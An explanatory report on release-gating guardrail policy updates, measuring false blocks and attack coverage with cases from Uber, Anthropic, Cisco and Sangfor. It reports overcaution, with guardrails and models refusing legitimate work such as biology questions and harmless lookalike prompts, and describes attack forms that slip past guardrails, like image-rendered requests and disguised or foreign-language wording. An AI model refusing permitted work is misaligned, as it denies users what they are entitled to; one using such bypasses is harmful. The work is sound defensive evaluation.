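# Testing and approving updates to AI guardrail policies: over-refusal, attack coverage and tamper-evident records

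## What does a release gate for a guardrail policy decide?

A guardrail is a filter, separate from the main AI model, that checks requests, responses or actions and can block them. Companies that offer customers an assistant built on a large language model often run a guardrail alongside it. A guardrail policy is the set of rules that determines what the guardrail blocks. A release gate is a check that a proposed new version of those rules, the candidate policy, must pass before it may replace the active policy, the version now enforced. For this check, the operator needs to measure how much legitimate work the candidate would block and how many attacks it would let through.

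### Where a guardrail sits, and what its policy is made of

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrails around Uber's customer-facing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. An input guardrail checks each request before the agent receives it, and an output guardrail checks the agent's answer before the user sees it. The conversation waits for both checks, so Uber wants nine in ten guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Neither guardrail inspects the agent's intermediate tool calls.

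Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. But refusals trained into a model's weights are expensive to change, and nothing else stops an attacker who gets past them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons for a separate guardrail and describes the one that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, runs in production. That guardrail is a small classifier, a model that only sorts text into classes, with 1.7 billion parameters.

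A system can pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. When the biology guardrail on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fires, the system hands the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback.

A guardrail policy can take several forms, and a single product may combine most of them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for a guardrail service from Amazon's cloud business, lists exact words to block, text patterns written as regular expressions, described topics to deny, logical rules for checking answers, and filters for categories such as hate and violence. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* explains that an operator sets each category filter to None, Low, Medium or High, and can use separate settings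 for prompts and responses. Each setting is effectively a threshold that determines how readily the filter is triggered.

Cisco's guardrail has three parts that need updating: text-pattern rules in YARA (a rule language first made for spotting malware), machine-learning models, and the code that combines their outputs into one verdict (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, 2025).

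Other operators write the policy in ordinary language and have a classifier read it each time it judges a request, so they can edit the policy without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which accompanies a classifier built for this purpose, recommends a document in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples close to the line. The guide puts the best length at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) and warns against hedges such as "usually". Uber also uses this method. Each agent has lists of allowed and blocked intents, for requests and for responses, and one shared classifier reads the relevant lists and returns a single token, allow or block. Anthropic instead turns its biology rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, into training data and retrains the classifier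 on it, so editing the rules also changes the model.

The form matters for testing because it determines how widely an edit can change the guardrail's behavior. Swanda and colleagues find the effect of a new pattern rule fairly predictable, whereas a retrained model may start blocking inputs that the previous version allowed and that the update was not meant to affect.

### Why policies keep changing

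New attacks are the most obvious cause. From April to June 2026, Sangfor had to add 15 new threat scenarios to its guardrail. Its staff had previously added three or four a month by hand. Ming and colleagues sort such threats by whether the form or the harm is new. A user might rewrite a forbidden request in classical Chinese, or use ordinary wording to ask for something the guardrail never learned to treat as harmful, such as help with gambling.

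A guardrail may also block customers who try an agent's new tool or feature if its list of allowed intents was written before the product changed.

Users also complain about blocked work. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the result as "a flood of false positives". In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. It gave no comparable figure for harmful and dual-use research content, reporting only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on it.

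The same company can also create pressure in the opposite direction. Two months earlier, after users objected to hidden restrictions on using Fable 5 for frontier AI development, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined those classifiers against new threats.

An update to the main model is a reason to retest a guardrail policy, even if nobody has edited the policy or its thresholds. Some guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, so their behaviour depends on that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the model without changing the threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

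Swanda and colleagues treat updates as one of the hardest parts of running a guardrail. They cite incidents in 2010, 2012 and 2024 when security vendors' updates broke critical customer infrastructure.

### Two ways to be wrong

By convention, "block" is the positive class, so a "positive" here is a request that the guardrail blocks. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows |
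| --- | --- | --- |
| Should be blocked | correct block (true positive, TP) | miss (false negative, FN) |
| Legitimate | false block (false positive, FP) | correct allow (true negative, TN) |

Two error rates follow:

- false-block rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate cases that the guardrail blocks
- miss rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of cases that should be blocked but get through

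The two rates are measured on different groups of requests, and it is easy to improve one by making the other worse. A policy that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Sangfor's March 2026 guardrail erred in this direction on one new kind of attack, harmful requests framed as role-play. It caught 97.4% of the harmful cases but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it erred the other way and caught only 42.6% of the harmful cases.

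Wording alone can move both rates. Pal and colleagues ran one classifier on the same labelled test messages under five versions of the policy:

| Policy given to the classifier | Miss rate | False-block rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed intents | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised once after studying its errors | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| List of blocked intents only | 49.0% | 8.7% |
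| Revised allowed list plus blocked list | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The revised list of allowed intents is easy to approve because it halves misses while false blocks hold steady. Moving from there to the last row is a trade-off, since it removes more than half of the remaining misses but more than doubles the false blocks. Pal and colleagues prefer the revised list on its own, but an operator who fears one successful attack more than a thousand annoyed customers could reasonably choose the configuration in the last row.

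Both rates also depend on what someone has decided should be blocked, and an operator can't tell from test results whether that decision is right. Uber's researchers tested messages that mix a proper request with an improper one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The false-block rate is 3.6% if those messages are labelled as blockable and 17.1% if they are labelled as acceptable, although the guardrail's decisions are the same. Anthropic makes a similar choice when it counts dual-use work such as virology as content to be blocked. Under that definition, a fallback counts as a correct block even when the user is a virologist with an honest purpose.

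### Rare attacks and the base rate

When attacks are rare, a guardrail with a false-block rate of only 1% can still block more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. It blocks 950 attacks and 9,990 legitimate requests, so about 9% of its 10,940 blocks are correct.

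Catching more attacks barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the guardrail caught all 1,000 attacks at the same false-block rate, that share would still be only about 9%. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would leave 999 wrong blocks beside the 950 correct ones, raising the share to about 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor.

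Guardrail researchers now find the same thing with real detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. For one fine-tuned detector, 89.3% of alarms are right when one message in ten is an attack, but only 7.0% are right when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that raises 12.2 false alerts for each true one when 2% of cases are attacks. That detector ranks attacks above harmless activity quite well (an AUROC of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so a detector can have a respectable ranking score and still raise mostly false alerts. It also flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of the harder benign ones. The worked example uses a single rate for all legitimate requests, but in practice false blocks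 will probably fall most heavily on users whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

Differences of tenths of a percentage point therefore matter to a release gate. If a candidate policy raises the false-block rate from 0.1% to 1%, the test score changes by less than one point, but the guardrail blocks 8,991 more legitimate requests in every million requests it handles. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% in production and a miss rate below 2%. Whether most of its blocks are correct depends on how common attacks are in its traffic and on how many customers ask off-topic questions, which an Uber policy may also require the guardrail to block.

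A policy can be acceptable even if a low share of its blocks are correct. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through a similar table for defences against deception, the acceptable share depends on the burden an intervention imposes and the harm it prevents. For example, more false alarms can be justified for a call-back before a large bank transfer than for blocking routine calls. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it blocked nearly all biology at launch.

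### One update from draft to enforcement

In an invented example, a travel company's booking assistant runs under policy version 14, which forbids sending booking details to any e-mail address outside the customer's account. Customers complain that they cannot send an itinerary to a spouse. An analyst copies version 14, changes the rule so that one itinerary may go to an address the customer types in, and freezes the result as a candidate, version 15. The first test runs 5,000 legitimate requests through both versions, none of them taken from the complaints that prompted the change. Version 14 blocks 110 and version 15 blocks 40. The second test uses 1,200 known attacks, sorted by type. Both versions block nearly the same number overall, but of 50 attacks in which someone poses as the traveller's secretary, version 14 blocks 48 and version 15 only 31. At least 17 of these are regressions,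 cases that the active policy handles correctly and the candidate gets wrong. Version 15 fails the gate, and version 14 stays in force. The analyst tightens the rule to make version 16. On fresh cases, it keeps most of the reduction in blocked legitimate requests and blocks the secretary attacks as often as version 14 did. A colleague who had no part in the drafting reviews the results and approves version 16. The company files an approval record with the tests, the results, the approver's name and the policy's digest, a short fingerprint computed from its exact text. Version 16 then runs in shadow mode, where the company records its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them. After that, it goes live for a small share of customers before becoming the active policy.

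Uber follows a similar order, with independent human review before every activation. Sangfor automates more of the process. People confirm the threat that starts a round and take over if retraining fails twice, though Ming and colleagues also mention a release review. Cisco releases pattern rules quickly but takes days to weeks to release new models.

A release gate gives a yes or no, as a guardrail does, but it decides whether a candidate policy should replace the active one. It compares whole policies on cases whose right answers people have already settled, which can take hours. The guardrail has a fraction of a second to judge each live request, with no settled answer to check against. A wrong decision at the gate can also affect many more requests. A single false block affects one request from one user, while a bad candidate that passes the gate repeats its mistake on every similar request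 until someone notices and restores the old policy. The guardrail has to act on every request, but the gate can reject a candidate and leave the active policy running unchanged. If the candidate was meant to close a hole that attackers are already using, rejecting it leaves that hole open.

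## How is a candidate policy tested for refusing legitimate requests?

An operator tests a candidate policy for over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of legitimate requests, by running a benign workload through both the candidate and the active policy and counting the requests each one blocks. A benign workload is a collection of legitimate requests that represents what users do. Most of the work is choosing these requests and checking that they are legitimate, since the same guardrail can block 0.3% of one supposedly benign collection and 10% of another.

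### Where benign test cases come from

Operators draw benign cases from three places: samples of real traffic, curated routine tasks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A random sample of real traffic shows how often users will run into a false block, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that hurt only a few people. If one request in a thousand comes from a nurse asking about overdoses, a sample of 5,000 will contain about five of them, and a candidate policy that blocks all five adds only 0.1 percentage points to the measured false-block rate. The current policy also affects the sample, since users probably stop asking about subjects they have learned the assistant won't discuss.

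Curated routine tasks are requests that the product must handle and that nobody could object to. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which proposes a defence that repeatedly checks a model's answer as the model writes it, uses seven standard benchmarks of such tasks to test for wrongful refusals, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Blocking an arithmetic problem is plainly a mistake, so the label is not in dispute. These tasks are useful for exposing gross faults, and one family of defences in that comparison often rejected benign queries at double-digit rates. A refusal rate near zero is less informative, because routine tasks seldom resemble the requests that a policy prohibits.

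Some tests use harmless requests deliberately written to resemble harmful ones. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), and OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), established this kind of test. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process. A filter that reacts to the word alone will block that request. These tests show which harmless requests a policy mistakes for attacks, but not how many users those mistakes will affect, because the benchmark's designers chose how many requests of each kind to include.

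XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts as well as 250 harmless ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a policy that allowed everything would get a perfect score. One fine-tuned model in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) was both too strict and too lax, refusing 9.2% of the harmless prompts and only 76% of the unsafe ones.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports results for several guardrails on all three kinds of material. The figures below show the percentage of user requests that each guardrail blocked. Alpaca is a set of everyday instructions, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

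| Guardrail | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.62 | 5.47 | 1.07 | 8.64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.24 | 10.32 | 7.65 | 0.30 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 0.55 | 14.98 | 3.82 | 8.72 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.39 | 9.95 | 10.46 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.43 | 13.02 | 12.88 | 7.71 |

All five do very well on Alpaca, with nearly the same results. They differ more on the lookalike prompts, but which one is best depends on the benchmark. WildGuard has the lowest block rate of the five on XSTest and nearly the highest on OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard blocks almost nothing on OR-Bench and 7.65% of prompts on XSTest. An operator who tested on only one of these two benchmarks could easily approve the wrong candidate.

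In the WildChat column, three of the five guardrails block more of these ordinary conversations than of either set of lookalikes. *PGuard* classes the conversations as benign, but real users sometimes ask for things that a guardrail should block. Unless someone has checked each conversation, some of that 5% to 15% may have been blocked correctly.

### What recent benchmark scores can and can't show

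XSTest can still catch a candidate policy that refuses far too many harmless prompts, but it has become too easy to tell two decent policies apart with much precision. The guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flags 4.8% of its harmless prompts, or 12 out of 250. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several over-refusal benchmarks. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, or one to seven prompts, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

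A detector's published rate of refusing benign prompts can differ widely between papers, even on the same benchmark. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a detector called GradSafe rejects three of 1,805 benign prompts. A thousand of those prompts come from OR-Bench, so its rate there is at most 0.3%. *PGuard* reports a rate of 5.93% for GradSafe on OR-Bench, about twenty times that maximum. The two evaluations may have used different base models, thresholds or samples of prompts. A published rate is therefore a poor limit to set for a candidate policy, and the operator learns more by running the candidate and the active policy on the same cases.

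General benchmarks may also miss the innocent requests that matter most to a particular product. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers only biological research, with 141 prompts tested on 19 models. Each model also gets 15 separate control prompts, five times each, that it should refuse. A well-aligned model, by the benchmark's standard, refuses at least 95% of the time, or at least 72 of the 75 attempts. An operator can build a similar small set for its own product by writing, for each rule in the policy, the innocent requests that come closest to breaking it. For the travel company, one such request would be a customer asking to have an itinerary sent to a spouse's work address.

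### Deciding what counts as a block

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts every unanswered benign prompt as a false refusal, whether the guardrail or the main model refused it. This reflects the user's perspective, since the request goes unanswered either way. But the distinction matters to an operator editing a guardrail policy, because the edit can't change what the main model refuses on its own.

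Both causes are often substantial. When Jordan ran the harder part of OR-Bench on Anthropic's Opus 5, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused a further 6.2%. A better filter policy could remove at most the 17.4%, and the model might then refuse some of the prompts the filter let through. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the model refused 8 of 100 benign prompts without a guard model and 26 with one, so the guard was responsible for 18. An operator who didn't test the model without the guard would blame the guard for all 26.

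The refusal rate again depended on the test prompts. A safety instruction added to the prompt, with no filter, led to refusals on 39% of those 100 benign prompts and 86% of a sample from OR-Bench.

Testers can easily miss some blocks because the user still receives an answer. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own apps had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer flagged prompts. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A tester who read only the answers would have counted those prompts as allowed. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback, so the measured block rate could differ widely between tests of the same policy.

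Uber's system has a hidden block of this kind. It rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before it reaches the guardrail's classifier, and these prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. Pal and colleagues do not say whether their production false-block rate, below 1%, includes these rejections. If the rate excludes them and most of the long prompts are legitimate, the length limit blocks more legitimate requests than the classifier does.

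### Labelling real traffic without circular reasoning

Requests from live traffic have no labels. The easiest way to label them is to use the active policy's own decisions, but this makes the test circular. Every false block by the active policy would count as correct, and a candidate that fixed the mistake would appear to have missed an attack. If the travel company used version 14's decisions as labels, every itinerary for a spouse that a later version allowed would count as a missed attack.

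Uber has a stronger model judge each sampled interaction. The judge receives the interaction and a description of what the agent may do, but not the guardrail's decision, so it can't simply copy that decision. People then settle the cases where the judge and guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, before these cases count toward the reported error rates.

People need to check a sample of the cases where the judge agrees with the guardrail, because two language models that read the same rules can make the same mistake. Suppose a guardrail blocks 300 of 10,000 requests. The judge disagrees with 80 of these blocks, and people find that 60 of those 80 requests were legitimate. People also check 110 of the 220 blocks the judge agrees with and find 5 more legitimate requests, which suggests about 10 among the 220. The best estimate is therefore 70 false blocks, or about 0.7%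 of legitimate requests. If people had checked only the disagreements, they would have missed about one in seven of the false blocks.

The guardrail's block rate is not a substitute for this testing, though operators can be tempted to use it as one. Pal and colleagues warn against treating block rates, or disagreements between two policies, as error rates. Staff can use a jump in either to decide where to look, but it could come from a wave of attacks as well as from a worse policy.

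Uber also keeps messages from related conversations, and near-copies of the same message, together in either the examples that inspire a change or the held-out set that tests it. Otherwise an analyst could fix one customer's complaint and then appear to confirm the fix by testing it on a slightly reworded copy. Uber caps the number of examples from each source so that no single busy user or attacker dominates the sample.

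### What Uber's tests found

Uber chose the classifier model for Persona Guardrail, its system of input and output checks, largely by how the candidates performed on benign queries. Pal and colleagues compared five models on queries to one representative production agent, using three benign sets (the most frequent queries, a random sample, and a larger collection) and a set of attacks.

| Model | Frequent queries approved | Random queries approved | Extensive set approved | Attacks approved | Median latency |
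| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 67% | 53% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 83% | 77% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 93% | 85% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99% | 96% | 96% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 15% | 95 ms |

The smallest model would beat the one Uber deployed if only attacks and speed counted, but it blocks half of the agent's most common queries, which would make the agent useless. The deployed model approves 99% to 100% of benign queries but lets through more of these attacks than any other model in the table. Qwen3-VL-30B approved nearly as many benign queries and missed half as many attacks, but it was too slow to meet Uber's limit.

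The table's rounding is too coarse for a release gate, because an approval rate of 99% could mean a false-block rate anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%.

Uber has also published a benchmark, PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation), and used it to compare its five ways of wording a policy. Most of PAGE consists of 2,076 messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Of the 1,004 benign messages among these, people wrote 168 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other 836. Uber chose a model from a different family than its classifier so that the classifier would never classify its own writing.

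PAGE takes its labels from the same list of allowed intents that the guardrail enforces, so it can show whether the classifier applies the list correctly, but not whether the list omits something customers legitimately want. If the travel assistant's list omitted wheelchair bookings, a request for one would be labeled "block", and blocking it would count as correct. Uber looks for such gaps in production traffic, where developers and security analysts review misclassified interactions and consider whether to expand the list. It also requires a candidate to pass on both production and curated examples.

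An overall rate can hide a bad result for one group of users. Uber's revised list had a false-block rate of 3.6% overall, but the rate was 0.8% for the travel assistant and 6.4% for the banking assistant.

The 3.6% false-block rate rises to 17.1% if mixed messages count as legitimate. PAGE contains 180 mixed messages, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data to an outsider, and the guardrail blocked 166 of them. Adding the 36 false blocks among the 1,004 benign messages gives 202 blocked out of 1,184.

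Either label is defensible, because a guardrail that can only allow or block cannot separate the two halves of the message. Allowing the whole message may carry out the improper half, while blocking it denies the customer a legitimate booking. The operator can set the labelling rule before testing and apply it to both policies. If the rule changed between two tests, a candidate could appear almost five times worse than the active policy without behaving any differently.

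PAGE also shows that over-refusal can rise while accuracy improves. To check that its revisions worked on unseen cases, Uber split the benchmark into three parts and tested each successive version on a new part. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. The last revision nearly halved the miss rate, from 5.1% to 2.7%, but raised the false-block rate from 2.7% to 3.9%. With about 335 benign messages in each part, the increase is roughly four messages, so it may well be chance. A gate based only on accuracy would not have detected the increase, whether or not it was due to chance.

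### Why agents need a stricter limit

A false-block rate that is tolerable in a chat can be ruinous for an agent that works through a long task. If a guardrail checks every step, each check is another opportunity for a mistake. Let *p* be the chance of a false block at each step and *n* the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

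With *p* = 1% and *n* = 50, this comes to 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, so a guardrail that judges 99% of legitimate steps correctly interrupts about 39% of legitimate 50-step tasks.

To interrupt no more than 5% of 50-step tasks, a guardrail can block at most about 0.1% of legitimate steps. To interrupt no more than 1%, it can block at most about 0.02%, or one step in 5,000. Few of the guardrails in the tables above have block rates anywhere near that low, even on easy material.

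Steps in the same task are not independent. A security engineer's task might mention malware at every step and trip the guardrail repeatedly, while a task about spreadsheets never does. This clustering reduces the number of tasks interrupted, but it can leave the security engineer unable to complete anything. A false-block rate of 1% per step could interrupt anywhere from 1% of tasks, if those tasks are blocked at every step and the rest never are, to 50%, if no task is blocked more than once. The operator therefore has to run whole tasks and count how many finish.

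The calculation applies in full only to guardrails that inspect every step. Uber's guardrails skip the agent's tool calls, so one exchange involves two checks however long the agent works. The same calculation applies within a single answer in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which runs checks periodically while the model writes and counts an over-refusal if any check is triggered.

When a guardrail wrongly blocks a request, an agent that receives an outright refusal may have to stop, while one that falls back to a weaker model can continue, perhaps with worse results. Operators who use fallbacks therefore have reason to count stopped tasks separately from tasks that a weaker model finished.

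### Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology rules

Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards greatly reduced over-refusal. The launch classifier had a wide safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocked content that was very likely benign to make sure it caught harmful content. The blocked content included questions about lab results and symptoms.

Anthropic spent several weeks writing the new exceptions for benign uses and asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. It then retrained the classifier on data made from the revised rules, much as it had in its earlier work on Constitutional Classifiers. This reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

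The update allowed everyday health questions, biology for students, and more clinical work by healthcare professionals. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In its post, Anthropic explains that legitimate work is hard to separate from dangerous work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

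The 85% reduction in fallbacks is hard to interpret because it counts both correct and false blocks, and Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either version of the classifier. Suppose that, of every 100 fallbacks at launch, 88 were false blocks and 12 concerned dual-use work that the rules still restrict. An 85% reduction leaves 15 fallbacks. If these include all 12 restricted requests, the new classifier has cut false blocks from 88 to 3 without missing any of the 12. If they include only 8, false blocks have fallen from 88 to 7, but the classifier now misses a third of the restricted requests it used to catch.

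The missing figure would also help show how Anthropic reduced fallbacks. It could have just made the classifier less sensitive, which would let more restricted content through. Or it could have made the classifier better at telling restricted content from allowed content, which would reduce false blocks with little or no increase in misses. Anthropic describes the second, and the detailed exceptions and new training data make that plausible. But outsiders would need both error rates, from before and after the change, to confirm it.

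There was commercial pressure to make the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 1, 2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. The article also reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. That reduction may help less than it seems to in long tasks, because a session that goes from five interventions to two is still interrupted.

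Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, states that flagged biology and cybersecurity queries still go to less capable models, but that teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply to verification programs for adjusted safeguards. Each test case in the benign workload therefore has to record the user's status along with the request, because the guardrail may need to allow a virology question from a verified laboratory and block the same question from an anonymous account.

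## How is its coverage of known attacks tested?

A candidate policy that blocked nothing would pass every over-refusal test, so the operator also runs it against a collection of known attacks. Attack coverage is the share of these attacks that the guardrail blocks, broken down by type. The breakdown matters because the overall percentage can stay high while the guardrail misses most attacks of one type, and an attacker will keep using whichever type gets through.

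### Sorting attacks into a grid

Each attack in the collection has labels for its family (such as impersonation, role-play or disguised wording), intended harm, language, channel (such as typed text or an image), and whether it takes one message or a whole conversation. Each combination of labels is one cell of a grid.

Cisco attaches most of these labels when it creates its attacks. Swanda and colleagues describe its generator, which applies known attack techniques to each harmful aim on a list and stores the technique and harm category with every attack. The generator can also spread an attack over several turns, and Cisco translates its stored prompts into other languages. When an analyst adds a new technique, the generator can apply it to every aim on the list, which fills a whole row of the grid.

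A complete grid is usually out of reach. Ten families, eight harms, six languages, three channels and two conversation lengths make 2,880 cells, and 50 attacks in each would come to 144,000 cases. The operator has to choose which cells to fill first. Cisco has a score for ranking reports of new threats that could help with this choice:

P = (T + 0.5*M* + S + 0.5*E*) / 3

Here T is the priority of the technique, M the priority of the models it affects, S the credibility of the source, and E the ease of carrying out the attack.

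Suppose the travel company tests a candidate on 1,000 attacks and gets these results:

| Attack family | English, one message | English, several messages | Spanish, one message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation | 198 of 200 blocked | 98 of 100 | 58 of 60 |
| Role-play | 177 of 180 | 77 of 80 | 49 of 50 |
| Disguised wording | 147 of 150 | 58 of 60 | **20 of 50** |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 49 of 50 | no cases | 19 of 20 |

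The candidate blocks 950 of the 1,000 attacks, or 95%, but only 20 of the 50 Spanish attacks that use disguised wording, or 40%. If each of those Spanish attacks has an independent 60% chance of success, someone who tries three has about a 94% chance of getting at least one through. Even if the candidate blocked none of the 50, its overall score would still be 93%. The company could also raise the score to 97% without improving the guardrail, by adding 1,000 more English attacks of which the candidate blocks 990.

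A cell with no test cases doesn't affect the average score, but the guardrail may block every attack of that kind or none of them. A useful test report therefore lists the empty cells along with the scores.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how badly a guardrail can do on a form of input that nobody tests. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of two guardrails that read only text, first as typed text and then as images of the same words. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests but none of the images, so a test with only the typed requests would have given it a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 typed requests and none of the images. Both guardrails allowed every image, harmful or harmless, because the images never reached them. A third guardrail, which can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 requests in each form.

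Outsiders rarely see such a breakdown. Before releasing its August 2026 biology update, Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still identified harmful content, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. That could be true even if the classifier had become much weaker in one cell of the breakdown.

### Rule coverage

Rule coverage is the share of a policy's rules that have at least one test case the guardrail must block and at least one it must allow. The first case exposes a rule that never fires, and the second exposes a rule that fires on everything.

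RuleHub's *Policy Test Quality*, the documentation for a library of policies written as code, sets a similar standard. Each policy needs at least one blocked case and one passing case, and a policy with several blocking rules needs a blocked case for each of them. An automated check enforces this. If a policy is supposed to react to specific evidence, another check rejects it when its only blocking tests flip a general switch.

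Rule coverage and attack coverage can differ widely. A policy with 12 rules can reach 100% rule coverage with 24 cases, which is far too few to measure how well it resists attacks. But 1,200 attacks that all try to steal booking data wouldn't test a rule against promising refunds, so attack coverage wouldn't change if an analyst accidentally deleted that rule.

Rule coverage is harder to establish when the policy is in plain language. Uber's classifier returns only "allow" or "block", so a tester can't see which rule led to the decision. The tester can delete the rule from a test copy of the policy and run the case again. If the classifier still blocks it, the case isn't testing that rule.

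### Keeping past failures, and removing copies

When an attack gets past the active policy, the operator can keep it as a permanent regression case. An analyst reproduces the failure, saves the exact input with the correct decision, and gives it the same labels as the rest of the grid. It also helps to save a harmless request that closely resembles the attack. Every later candidate has to handle both correctly, so it can't pass by blocking everything on the subject. The travel company, for example, would keep the secretary attacks that version 15 newly allowed.

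Cisco compares old and new pattern rules on its entire stored collection of prompts, and its staff inspect the differences. This reveals changes that totals can hide. For example, the total number of blocked attacks stays the same if the new rules block 30 attacks that the old ones missed but miss 30 that the old ones blocked. The scan also takes fairly little compute, because Swanda and colleagues reuse cached scores for unchanged models.

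Past attacks can also form a larger test set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, reused about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It kept only exchanges by people whose attacks had never been used to train the classifiers. Splitting the data by person keeps one person's similar attacks together in either the training data or the test data, as Uber does with related conversations.

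A regression case loses some of its value once analysts have edited the policy to pass it. It still shows whether a fixed weakness has returned, but the operator needs held-out cases to find out how the guardrail handles a new attack of the same family. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit the guardrail to a limited set of cases.

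Near-copies can also inflate the score. Suppose a guardrail blocks 90 of 100 distinct attacks, and someone then adds 100 rewordings of one of the blocked attacks to the test. If the guardrail blocks all the rewordings too, it blocks 190 of 200, and its score rises from 90% to 95%.

A milder form of this problem affects the main automated test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on Anthropic's method. Its 5,681 held-out attacks all try to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks use many disguises, including some that were absent from the classifiers' training, so the test does measure resistance to disguise, but it is weaker evidence about other questions. The choice of questions can make a large difference. In the same paper's human red teaming, which also used ten questions, attackers got an answer to the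 hardest question in only 4 reports and to the easiest in more than 30. An operator can limit the effect by reporting results for each original question, or by giving each group of near-copies the weight of a single case.

Attacks that don't work on any model can also make a system look robust. Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model that hadn't been trained to refuse.

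### Blocks by the guardrail and refusals by the model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of those held-out attacks without a guardrail and more than 95% with one. The second figure overstates what the guardrail added, because it includes attacks that Claude would have refused without it.

Zhang and colleagues measure how many of a system's refusals come from the guardrail:

guardrail's own share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

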